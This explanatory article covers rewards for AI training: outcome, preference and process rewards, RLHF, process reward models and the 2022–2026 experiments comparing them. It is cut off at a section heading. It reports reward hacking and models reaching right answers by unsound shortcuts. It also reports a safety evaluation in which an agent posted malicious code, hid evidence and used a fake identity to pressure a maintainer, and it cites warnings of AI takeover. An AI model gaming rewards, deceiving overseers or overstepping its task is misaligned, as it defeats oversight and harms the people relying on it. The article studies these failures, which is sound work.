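# Rewarding Reasoning Processes Instead of Outcomes or Stated Preferences in AI Training

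## What a training reward can be attached to

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use it to turn language models, which initially predict the next piece of text, into chatbots, mathematical problem solvers and software agents. In most of this training, either a program checks the final result, such as whether the answer matches or the code passes its tests, or a model trained on people's preferences estimates how much they would like the reply. Researchers have also proposed rewards for how a result comes about. Some of these score the reasoning or planned actions that lead to it. Others score how the exchange affects the user, who may become better able to judge and decide or may just leave the judging to the system.

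### How a reward changes a policy

Researchers call the system under training the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in each situation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the idea with a thermostat. The situation is the current room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy flips the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. Switching the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one brings more reward, so over many trials the algorithm makes those choices more frequent, without anyone having to program in what a heater does.

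For a language model the situation is the prompt, and the action is usually the whole reply. The core of the update fits on one line:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(reply | prompt)

Here θ is the model's adjustable weights, and π(reply | prompt) is the probability that the policy gives that reply. The ∇ term is the direction to adjust the weights to make the reply more likely. Ψ is a number for how good the reply was, often measured against the average. Suppose the model writes four replies to the same problem, and two earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0. The average is 0.5, so the first two get Ψ = +0.5 and become more likely, while the other two get −0.5 and become less likely.

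Ψ applies to the whole reply, so the update carries no information about why the score was high. If a forty-line solution contains a bad argument in line 12 and the right answer in line 40, line 12 gets the same +0.5 as every other line.

Rewarding parts of a reply separately requires pieces that can be scored. A language model can provide them by writing out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each line of this text as a step. The model reads the problem and the steps so far, then writes the next step, so each step counts as a separate action. People can read and grade these steps, unlike the computations inside the network. The paper cautions that the written steps need not match the model's internal reasoning, most of which may happen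 in those computations.

### One request, four scores

Take a student who has to find the remainder that the square of an odd number leaves on division by 8, and to prove it by tomorrow. The remainder is always 1. A model might help in any of these ways:

- Reply A works out 1, 9, 25 and 49, finds a remainder of 1 each time, and announces cheerfully that the pattern holds for every odd number.
- Reply B writes the odd number as 2k + 1 and squares it to get 4k(k + 1) + 1. One of k and k + 1 must be even, so 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8 and the remainder is 1.
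- Reply C suggests writing the number as 2k + 1 and squaring it, asks the student what they notice about k(k + 1), and stops there.

The scores below are invented, but they show how far the choice of reward matters.

| | Result | Stated preference | Steps | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: four examples | 1 | high | four sound, the last one wrong | bad: the student now thinks examples prove a general claim |
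| B: full proof | 1 | high | all sound | unclear: the homework is done, by someone else |
| C: a hint | 0 | low from a student in a hurry, high from a tutor | all sound | good, if the student finishes the proof |

The first column is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. A program that checks for the number 1 gives A and B the same reward, and gives C none because C never states an answer. The second column depends on who is asked and when. A student may well rank B and C differently when tired at eleven at night than after the exam.

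A process reward, in the third column, goes to the individual steps. It detects the jump from four examples to all odd numbers, which the reward in the first column doesn't detect. But it can't rank B against C, since neither contains a mistake. Only the fourth column can put C first, and it is by far the hardest to fill in, because that requires finding out what the student can prove next week without help. The ranking in that column also depends on the student's goal. An engineer who needs this fact for a calculation and doesn't want to learn number theory is better off with B.

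Real models produce replies like Reply A. Uesato and colleagues give an example from a model they had trained on final answers alone. In the problem, a man goes out three times a day, changes his face mask twice each time, and does this for two days. The model correctly gets six masks a day, then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies six by two to get the right answer, 12. They picked the example because it was bad, so it is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that training on results can leave nonsense in place. They point out that such cases are harder to filter than ordinary mistakes, because a program can throw out a solution with a wrong answer, but someone has to read a solution to find bad reasoning behind a right one.

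They also expect the problem to be worse outside mathematics. A wrong step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding right answers indirectly favors right steps. In other domains bad conduct can help, as when manipulating a user may raise the satisfaction the user reports.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

The second column needs an indirect method, because nobody can ask a person about each of the millions of replies that a policy produces in training. The standard one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that it could work long before it was used to train chatbots. Non-experts compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. The agents learned the tasks from feedback on less than 1% of their interactions,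 without access to the true reward function. About an hour of human time was enough to train some new and complex behaviors. RLHF is appealing because people can often recognize good behavior that they could not specify in code.

With language models the procedure starts from a model that already follows instructions, and then runs as follows.

A reward can be attached to **comparisons** between replies. The model writes several replies to one prompt and people rank them. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training methods ChatGPT inherited, people ranked four to nine replies per prompt, according to Lambert, and a ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs.

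**Preference reward model.** Developers then train a second model to give each reply a score, r, so that the scores reproduce the human choices. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The exponent is −1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the predicted probability that a person picks A is 1/1.22, or about 82%. Training minimizes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.2 if the person picked A and about 1.7 if the person picked B. If the person picked B, training pushes the two scores toward each other.

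Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 100 to both leaves the 82% unchanged, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and it's impossible to tell from the comparison alone whether both replies were bad. The formula also has no term for why people chose as they did. If raters pick reply A over reply C 82% of the time, A should score 1.5 higher, whether they liked its accuracy or its cheerful tone. This is one way sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests) can enter the reward.

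**Optimization.** The policy now writes replies to fresh prompts, the preference reward model scores them, and the update from the previous pages of arithmetic does the rest. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

maximize: average r − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less it can change to raise its score. The penalty is there because the preference reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will produce outputs that score well but aren't what people want.

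RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes a newer one, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to mathematics problems or runs code against tests. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 went through a long stage of this training, and its final stage combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models. A single model can therefore train on the rewards in the first two columns of the table at once.

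### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. The high reward is essential to the definition because further training makes a successful hack more frequent. A policy that fails and scores badly is merely incompetent, and further training may fix it. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an early case in which a badly specified reward led a game-playing agent to prioritize collecting reward signals over other measures of success. If the designers of the student's tutor wanted proofs, reply A is also a small case of reward hacking.

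Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, exam results track learning reasonably well until schools start teaching to the exam. The law applies to all four columns of the table because each is a measure.

One response is to repair the measure each time someone catches a hack. Uesato and colleagues grant that this is possible but doubt that it is enough, since designers can penalize only what they detect. They ask, for example, how anyone would establish that a system had influenced its users' preferences. Rewarding steps also has a drawback, because a person must understand a step to judge it. Engineers can train a chip-layout system by measuring power consumption and chip area, but judging each placement decision would take detailed expertise in chip design. As a rule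 of thumb, the paper recommends rewarding outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and rewarding the process elsewhere.

### From approved actions to process-based feedback

The idea of rewarding an action before its results are known goes back at least to 2014, when the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents. His essay, reproduced on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, imagines an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after long thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh should give higher ratings to actions he expects to turn out better, so consequences still count, but only as far as he can foresee them. In the student's case, Hugh would rate the hint before anyone knew whether the student finished the proof.

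This limits how well Arthur can perform, because he takes an action only when it looks good to both him and Hugh. In chess, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano replies that the ratings are mostly hypothetical, so the Hugh who gives them can be far more capable than the real one. This Hugh can take hours over a decision that Arthur makes in a millisecond, use powerful computers and assistants, and judge tiny decisions, such as which line of play to examine next. An earlier, weaker agent can also help him judge its successor.

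In exchange, Christiano expects mistakes to do less damage. An agent given the wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction, whereas if Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, the agent will be half-hearted and Hugh will probably notice.

Arthur's behavior depends heavily on how Hugh rates actions. In one of the essay's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Ratings that reflect the stakes would fix this. If waiting always earned 0.995, say, because needless caution does little harm, Arthur would wait. Christiano left larger questions open, especially whether anyone could build a capable agent of this kind without goal-seeking reappearing somewhere inside it.

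The current terms date from April 2022, when Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organization Ought contrasted "process-based" systems with "outcome-based" ones. They argued for the former, partly because measures of outcomes may not distinguish what seems good from what is good. That November, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind adopted the distinction and ran what they believed to be the first experiments framed in those terms. They defined outcome-based feedback as supervising the final result, and process-based feedback as supervising each step, including the last. They apply the distinction to any sequence of actions, so it covers Arthur's choices as well as lines of algebra. Judging a step correct is still different from approving of it, because a step can be correct without helping to reach the goal, while approval is meant to take account of where an action is likely to lead.

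Christiano went on to help invent RLHF at OpenAI, but by late 2026 he was warning about its limits. That November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, named after the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, and as putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he and Hinton connected this risk to training. They called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", saying it gives a system an incentive to score highly but does not teach it to genuinely help people.

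Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub while pursuing its assigned challenge. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second identity, posing as an ordinary user, to argue that the request was reasonable. A scorer that checked only whether the agent completed the challenge could miss this behavior, though the example does not by itself show which training reward, if any, produced it.

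Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes an interview in which Christiano said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

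## Scoring each step of a model's reasoning

The face-mask solution showed that training on final answers can leave bad reasoning in place, but not how often this happens. Two studies from 2026 tried to count such cases, one in small models during training and the other in finished frontier models.

### What a right answer can hide

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 puzzle tasks with a reward for the final answer alone. They wanted to know whether the model's answer depends on the chain of thought it writes first. To find out, they cut the chain off after its first k tokens (word fragments), forced the model to answer at once, and recorded the probability p_k that it gave to its original answer. They then compared p_k with p_T, the probability after the full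 chain of T tokens:

Causal importance = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) is zero when the two probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a 90% probability before writing anything and stays there to the end, every term is about zero, and the chain contributed nothing to the answer. If the probability stays at 10% until the last few lines and then jumps to 90%, most of the terms are large.

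Their other measure, sufficiency, measures whether a reader could get the answer from the chain. They delete the answer from the text and have a second model guess it twice, once with the question and once without. The chain passes if the two guesses match. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with steps missing.

Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. So training on answers doesn't generally ruin the reasoning, but it doesn't reliably improve it either. Both measures rose consistently only where accuracy had increased by more than 50 points.

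This is probably because the model could do many of these puzzles without any written working. To check, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, it scored about 5 points higher on average than the model trained with reasoning. On the remaining tasks, the model trained with reasoning scored 18 points higher. These results come from a 3-billion-parameter model doing puzzles and may not apply to a frontier model doing research mathematics, which would be hard to do without written working.

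Two remedies helped. On eight of the worst tasks, the researchers first had the model imitate 64 worked explanations from a stronger model. Causal importance then ended near 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency near 0.65 instead of below 0.1. The other remedy was to add one of the two measures to the outcome reward, after which both measures rose and accuracy held steady. This is an unusual process reward because it doesn't depend on whether a step is true. A policy could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its chain, but the gains held under a stricter version of the measure that removes paraphrases of the question.

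Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied how often frontier models replace the essential step of a problem with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula, extrapolating from a few cases, or recalling a likely answer and checking that it fits. A panel of up to three language models flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to contest problems, and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Among answers marked correct, the share with a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1.

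The reliability of these figures depends on the panel, which missed 39% of the real shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions when compared with the labels of PhD-level experts. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds. That holds for the expert sample, where about a third of solutions took shortcuts. But with these error rates, a panel overcounts shortcuts whenever fewer than roughly 30% of solutions take them, so the smaller figures could be too high.

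The definition is also debatable in borderline cases. In one example, the problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until it found six primes with the right product. The paper counts this as a hack because the problem was meant to be solved with number theory. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so the search does establish the answer. Inferring a general law from four cases, on the other hand, leaves a real gap in the argument, and the headline rates combine both kinds of hack.

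A further experiment suggests that much of this credit came from shortcuts. The researchers told three strong models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to abstain. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and abstentions rose from zero to 22.5%. Of the 8.2 points lost, 4.8 had come from shortcut answers and 3.4 from sound ones.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of training, because it tested finished models under ordinary prompts. Within the GPT and Gemini families, newer versions took fewer shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.8 took more than its predecessor. The study still raises a difficulty for process rewards, because every line of a shortcut can be correct. The student's Reply A contained four correct calculations before its unjustified leap, and a model that recalls an answer and checks it may never write a false line.

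### The two rewards as formulas

Call the problem x, the reasoning steps z₁ to z_T, and the final answer y. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the two rewards in this way:

R_outcome = 1 if the checker accepts y, and 0 otherwise

R_process = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t scores step t given x and the steps so far

Many systems mix them. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, use the fraction of correct steps as the process reward and a weight λ between 0 and 1:

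R = λ · R_process + (1 − λ) · R_outcome

A four-step solution that has one bad step but reaches the right answer by luck gets an outcome reward of 1 and a process reward of 0.75, so with λ = 0.5 its total reward is 0.875. A five-step solution that goes wrong only in the last step gets an outcome reward of 0 and a process reward of 0.8, for a total of 0.4. Under the outcome reward alone, it would get 0, the same as gibberish.

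Scoring steps normally requires a trained model, which creates the basic trade-off. According to *VeriGate* (2026), process rewards give finer guidance than outcome rewards but come from learned models that can be biased or badly calibrated, while outcome rewards are hard to game when the checker is trustworthy.

An outcome reward model (ORM) and a process reward model (PRM) can have the same architecture, but their labels mean different things. In the experiments by Uesato and colleagues, each is a language model that outputs "correct" or "incorrect" after every step of a solution. The ORM's label shows whether the final answer was right, so it is the same for every step. The PRM's label shows whether all the steps so far are right. A policy that maximizes the ORM score therefore selects steps likely to end in a right answer, while one that maximizes the PRM score selects steps unlikely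 to introduce a mistake.

A model's reasoning can avoid mistakes without making progress. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem at OpenAI while collecting data for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. In an early phase, their labelers picked acceptable next steps one at a time, and some solutions got stuck in endless runs of reasonable remarks that hardly brought them closer to an answer.

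### Where the step labels come from

The most direct way to score steps is to have a person read the solution and mark the first wrong one. Uesato and colleagues gave annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. If that mistake is in line 5 of a seven-line solution, lines 1 to 4 count as correct and lines 5 to 7 as incorrect, even if line 6 is correct arithmetic on the wrong number. They discarded about a fifth of the data, mostly because annotators disagreed, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

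Lightman and colleagues went much further with PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. Labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that seeing one method wouldn't bias them against others. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of screening questions.

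A PRM learns little from obvious mistakes, so the team mostly showed labelers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that had wrong final answers. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. In a smaller simulation, a similar way of choosing solutions made each label about 2.6 times as useful. The best-known set of process labels therefore relied on an outcome check to select solutions for people to label.

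Human labels are expensive, and a cheaper method estimates them by sampling. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is how often the model reaches the right answer. This requires no human labelers but a lot of computation, since 16 continuations from each of 20 steps makes 320 completions for one solution. The score also measures something slightly different from correctness, because a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may be unable to follow up a brilliant one.

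There are two natural ways to turn these counts into a reward, and one is unsafe. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares the chance of success after a step, known as its Q-value, with the change in that chance, known as its advantage. Suppose the sampling model starts a problem by picking a familiar method or a clever one equally often. The familiar method works 70% of the time whatever comes next. The clever one always works if the model finds the right second step, but the model finds it only 20% of the time. The chance of success at the start is therefore 45%.

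| | Q-values of the two steps | Sum of Q-values | Advantages of the two steps | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 0.70, 0.70 | 1.40 | +0.25, 0 | 0.25 |
| Clever method, done right | 0.20, 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.25, +0.80 | 0.55 |

A policy trained to maximize the sum of Q-values learns the familiar method and succeeds only 70% of the time. When advantages are summed instead, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final chance of success minus the starting chance, so the clever method scores higher. Jia and colleagues prove that maximizing the advantages of any sampling policy leads to the same best policy as maximizing the true reward, whereas maximizing Q-values can lead to a worse one.

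It's also possible to skip step labels altogether and let step scores fall out of a model trained on outcomes. One common form sets

r_t = β · log [ π(step t) / π_ref(step t) ]

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training and β is a constant. If π gives a step probability 0.2 and π_ref gave it 0.1, the step earns β · log 2, or about 0.69β. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. Training can therefore fit the total to whether the answer was right, and each step automatically gets a share. Whether the shares land on the right steps is another matter, because nothing in the training checks them directly.

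Some recent systems combine different sources of labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains one model on a few step labels and many outcome labels. The model estimates whether each step introduces an error into the reasoning so far or corrects an earlier one. Modern models often notice an error and go back to fix it, and a rule that marks every step after the first mistake as wrong cannot credit the correction.

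### Choosing among solutions and training on the scores

The simplest way to use a PRM doesn't change the policy. In this method, called best-of-N, the policy writes N solutions to a problem, the PRM scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A variant adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If three solutions end in 12 with scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, and one ends in 14 with a score of 0.9, the variant picks 12 because its total is 1.1, compared with 0.9 for 14.

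Either way, the step scores have to be combined into one number, and the result depends on how that is done. The two solutions below have four steps each, and their scores are again invented.

| Step scores | Minimum | Product | Average | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.95, 0.30, 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first solution has one step that is probably wrong. It ranks below the second solution by the minimum or the product of the step scores, ties with it by the average, and ranks above it by the last score. Both solutions would fail a pass mark of 0.5 if scored by the product.

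Each rule makes sense under some interpretation of the scores. If a score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is right. The product also penalizes long solutions, since twenty steps at 0.95 each give only 0.36. If the labels mean "everything so far is correct", as in the 2022 experiments, the last score is supposed to cover the whole solution, and a 0.97 right after a 0.30 is a sign that the PRM is inconsistent. But if the fourth step corrects the third, 0.97 may be fair and the minimum too harsh.

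Lightman and colleagues found little difference between picking solutions by the product of their step scores, which got 78.2% of problems right, and picking them by the minimum, which got 77.6%.

It matters much more in training, where process rewards let the update use a different Ψ for each step instead of one for the whole reply. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) found that 88% of 3,000 wrong solutions collected during training began with at least one correct step, and the correct opening made up 34% of the solution on average. A plain outcome reward makes that opening less likely along with the error that follows it. The paper's method penalizes the solution only from the first error on.

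Standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so a solution's total reward is the sum of its step scores. Both solutions in the table have a sum of 3.20. Adding a harmless restatement worth 0.95 to the first raises its sum to 4.15, even though the bad step is still there. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) identify this summing as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. They use the minimum step score instead, which stays at 0.30 when the restatement is added.

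Uesato and colleagues avoided summing step scores in another way. At each step, their policy proposed 96 possible next steps and the PRM picked the best one. This was repeated until the policy reached an answer. They then trained the policy to imitate the resulting solutions.

### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

Uesato and colleagues' paper is often cited for reducing the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% came from earlier work on a different model, PaLM-540B, which had seen only a few examples in its prompt. The 3.4% came from a policy trained against an ORM, a reward model trained on outcome labels. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure the effect of process feedback.

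The fairer comparison is among the paper's own 70-billion-parameter models, all tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In the table, "imitation" means training on human-written solutions, which the paper counts as process-based. "Answers only" means training on the model's own solutions that reached the right answer.

| Training | How the final solution is chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
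|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| ORM as reward | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then ORM as reward | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then PRM as reward | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Process and outcome training consistently reach similar final-answer accuracy, and outcome training needs far less labeling: a few tokens per problem instead of a written solution of hundreds. But outcome training produces much less reliable reasoning. When models were trained on answers alone, 12.4% of their correct answers came from solutions with a flawed step, even when an outcome reward model (ORM) picked the solution. That is about three times the rate for models trained by imitation.

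Surprisingly, the ORM, a reward model trained only on final answers, removed most of the bad reasoning. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels it was trained on 77% of the time. The researchers attribute this to recognizing a sound step being easier for the model than working out the answer, but they warn that this may be specific to mathematics.

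The small differences at the bottom of the table mean little, because each flaw rate is based on 200 solutions and raters often disagreed. For example, the 3.4% rate would be 0.0% if a flaw counted only when both raters saw it, and 6.8% if one rater was enough.

A year later, Lightman and colleagues found that process labels clearly worked better than outcome labels, using models built from GPT-4 on the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset. When choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, their PRM selected a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat the ORM and majority voting at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number rose. On recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and contest mathematics, with 100 solutions per problem, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

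The two large reward models had trained on different data, so the team ran a more controlled comparison at small scale. The large PRM labeled identical sets of solutions in different ways, in place of human labelers. Step labels still gave better results at every dataset size, whether the outcome labels came from checking the final answer or from the large PRM's assessment of the whole solution. The PRM's outcome labels worked better than those from answer checking because they don't reward correct answers reached by luck.

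Lightman and colleagues think scale best explains why they found an advantage for process supervision when the earlier team found a tie. They had labels on 75,000 solutions, compared with the earlier team's 1,560, and their results show that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. Difficulty also matters. Nearly every solution to a hard problem contains an error, so marking a solution wrong adds little information unless the label also shows where the error is.

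The teams also measured different things. Lightman and colleagues never trained a policy on their PRM, and they graded the chosen solutions only on final answers. Their result shows that a PRM is good at picking right answers from a set of candidates, but it does not show that training on one produces sound reasoning. The smaller 2022 study is more informative on that question.

### Is step labeling necessary in principle?

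Jia and colleagues argue that the apparent advantage of step labels may not be fundamental. Suppose each solution comes with a single total score. Fit a function that scores individual steps, choosing it so that its step scores add up as closely as possible to the known totals. Their main theorem bounds how far this function can mislead:

| predicted reward of π − true reward of π | ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n )

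Here π is any policy, H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored solutions, |R| is the number of step-scoring functions considered, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio between how often π takes a step in a given situation and how often the data contain that step in that situation.

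Totals can be enough to fit a function that scores each step, even though errors can cancel within a total. If two steps always occur together, the function might score the first 0.2 too high and the second 0.2 too low and still get every total right, but this does no harm. If the data also contain the first step with other continuations, the function gets those totals wrong, and fitting corrects the error.

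The theorem assumes that the total is the sum of true step rewards, that the true scoring function is among the candidates, that the solutions are independent samples from one fixed policy, and that C is reasonably small. Under these assumptions, outcome supervision needs no more data than process supervision "up to polynomial factors" in H.

Those factors can be large. For a fixed error, the amount of data the bound requires, n, grows with the cube of the number of steps, H, so going from 10 steps to 40 multiplies it by 64. Real learning may need much less, since this is an upper bound. Still, a hundredfold difference in data would be consistent with the theorem, and would be enough to decide which kind of labels to buy. The better results from step labels in 2023 don't contradict the theorem.

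The coverage assumption also fits language models poorly. In a board game, many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so the data can cover a position without covering every route to it. When a model writes text, the position is everything written so far, which can be reached in only one way. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that covering steps then essentially means covering whole solutions, which can be exponentially harder. Process supervision has the same problem, so the two kinds of supervision may remain equal, but only in that both have weak guarantees.

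The assumption that step rewards add up to the outcome reward matters most when the reasoning is flawed. A solution that reaches the right answer by luck has an outcome reward of 1, even if its steps are unsound. If the true step rewards measure soundness, they no longer add up to the outcome reward, and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem does apply if they measure only progress toward a right answer, but then it has no bearing on soundness. It concerns how well a policy can learn to earn reward, so it doesn't affect the 19.8% and 12.4% in the 2022 table.

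### Recent comparisons and what developers use

Newer head-to-head tests mostly find that process rewards improve accuracy, but by widely varying amounts. The largest gain was in the smallest model, a 0.5-billion-parameter model that Palandye and colleagues trained on GSM8K, comparing its intermediate calculations with those in reference solutions. It solved 63.7% of test problems when trained with only process rewards and 53.8% with only outcome rewards. Mixtures with 90%, 50% and 10% process reward scored 61.1%, 57.4% and 49.3%, so the 10% mixture did worse than outcome rewards alone.

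On a sample of 45 problems in that paper, 10 of the process-only model's solutions (22%) were logically well formed, compared with 18 (40%) for the outcome-only model. This conflicts with the abstract, which also credits process rewards with sounder reasoning. The process-only model's solutions contained padding and contradictions, as one might expect from a reward that checks each calculation but not the argument. The mixture with 90% process reward did best, with 60% of its solutions well formed.

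A formal proof checker can replace a learned scorer for at least parts of the reasoning. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a set of facts and a claim. The model argues separately that the claim is true, that it is false and that it is undecidable, and then answers. It writes proofs for the first two arguments in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can verify, and each argument earns its own reward. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy to 93.67%, from 92.70% with outcome rewards.

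That gain is about 16 questions in a test of 1,700. As a control, the researchers also trained the model on random rewards, which raised its accuracy from 90.00% to 91.94%. So most of the improvement seen with the outcome reward came from something other than the reward's content. The placement of the process rewards mattered more than their presence. Accuracy dropped to 90.76% when the researchers applied each argument's reward to the whole reply, and to 72.75% when they swapped the rewards for "true" and "false".

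Combining the two kinds of reward looks like the best option on current evidence. In a write-up of the same project as *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Li and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.3% accuracy when trained on PRM scores alone, 48.3% on checked answers alone, and 53.3% on both. The PRM-only figure comes from before the model began to hack its reward. Using checked answers for a tenth of the training kept it stable for 500 steps.

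Leading developers now use rewards for checked answers as a standard part of training reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the clearest public account of why one of them decided against PRMs. Its first model, R1-Zero, learned from two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team had guessed that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model, so it put no constraints on the content of the reasoning.

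For the finished R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. This made the text easier to read but the model slightly worse at its tasks. A safety reward model also scored the entire reply, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. Whether rewards like these lead a model to leave things out of its written reasoning is a separate question.

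OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not published comparable detail on how much they score individual steps when training their current models, so DeepSeek's choice can't be taken to represent the whole industry. DeepSeek tried PRMs and gave up on them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which goes through the failed attempts listed in DeepSeek's report, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct. A learned PRM also needs repeated retraining, which takes computing power and complicates the rest of the training process. DeepSeek also wrote that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". "Inevitably" may be too strong, because Cheng and colleagues held off the hacking for 500 training steps with a few checked answers, although R1-Zero trained for far longer, at 10,400 steps.

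## How models exploit step-by-step scores

DeepSeek's remark that hacking is inevitable fits the runs in which a PRM was the only source of reward. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in all of their PRM-only runs. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. Using the minimum step score instead delayed the hacking until training step 270 but didn't prevent it.

A PRM learns to predict the labels that people or programs gave to a collection of solutions. Valid steps in such a collection tend to look alike, with tidy notation and a "therefore" in the right place, so a high score can come from a step's appearance as well as its logic. This hardly matters when the PRM grades ordinary solutions, but it matters a great deal in training, because the policy tries a huge number of variations and the update reinforces whichever ones score highest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement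 Learning* warns that a policy trained this way may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

### Empty replies, giant steps and padding

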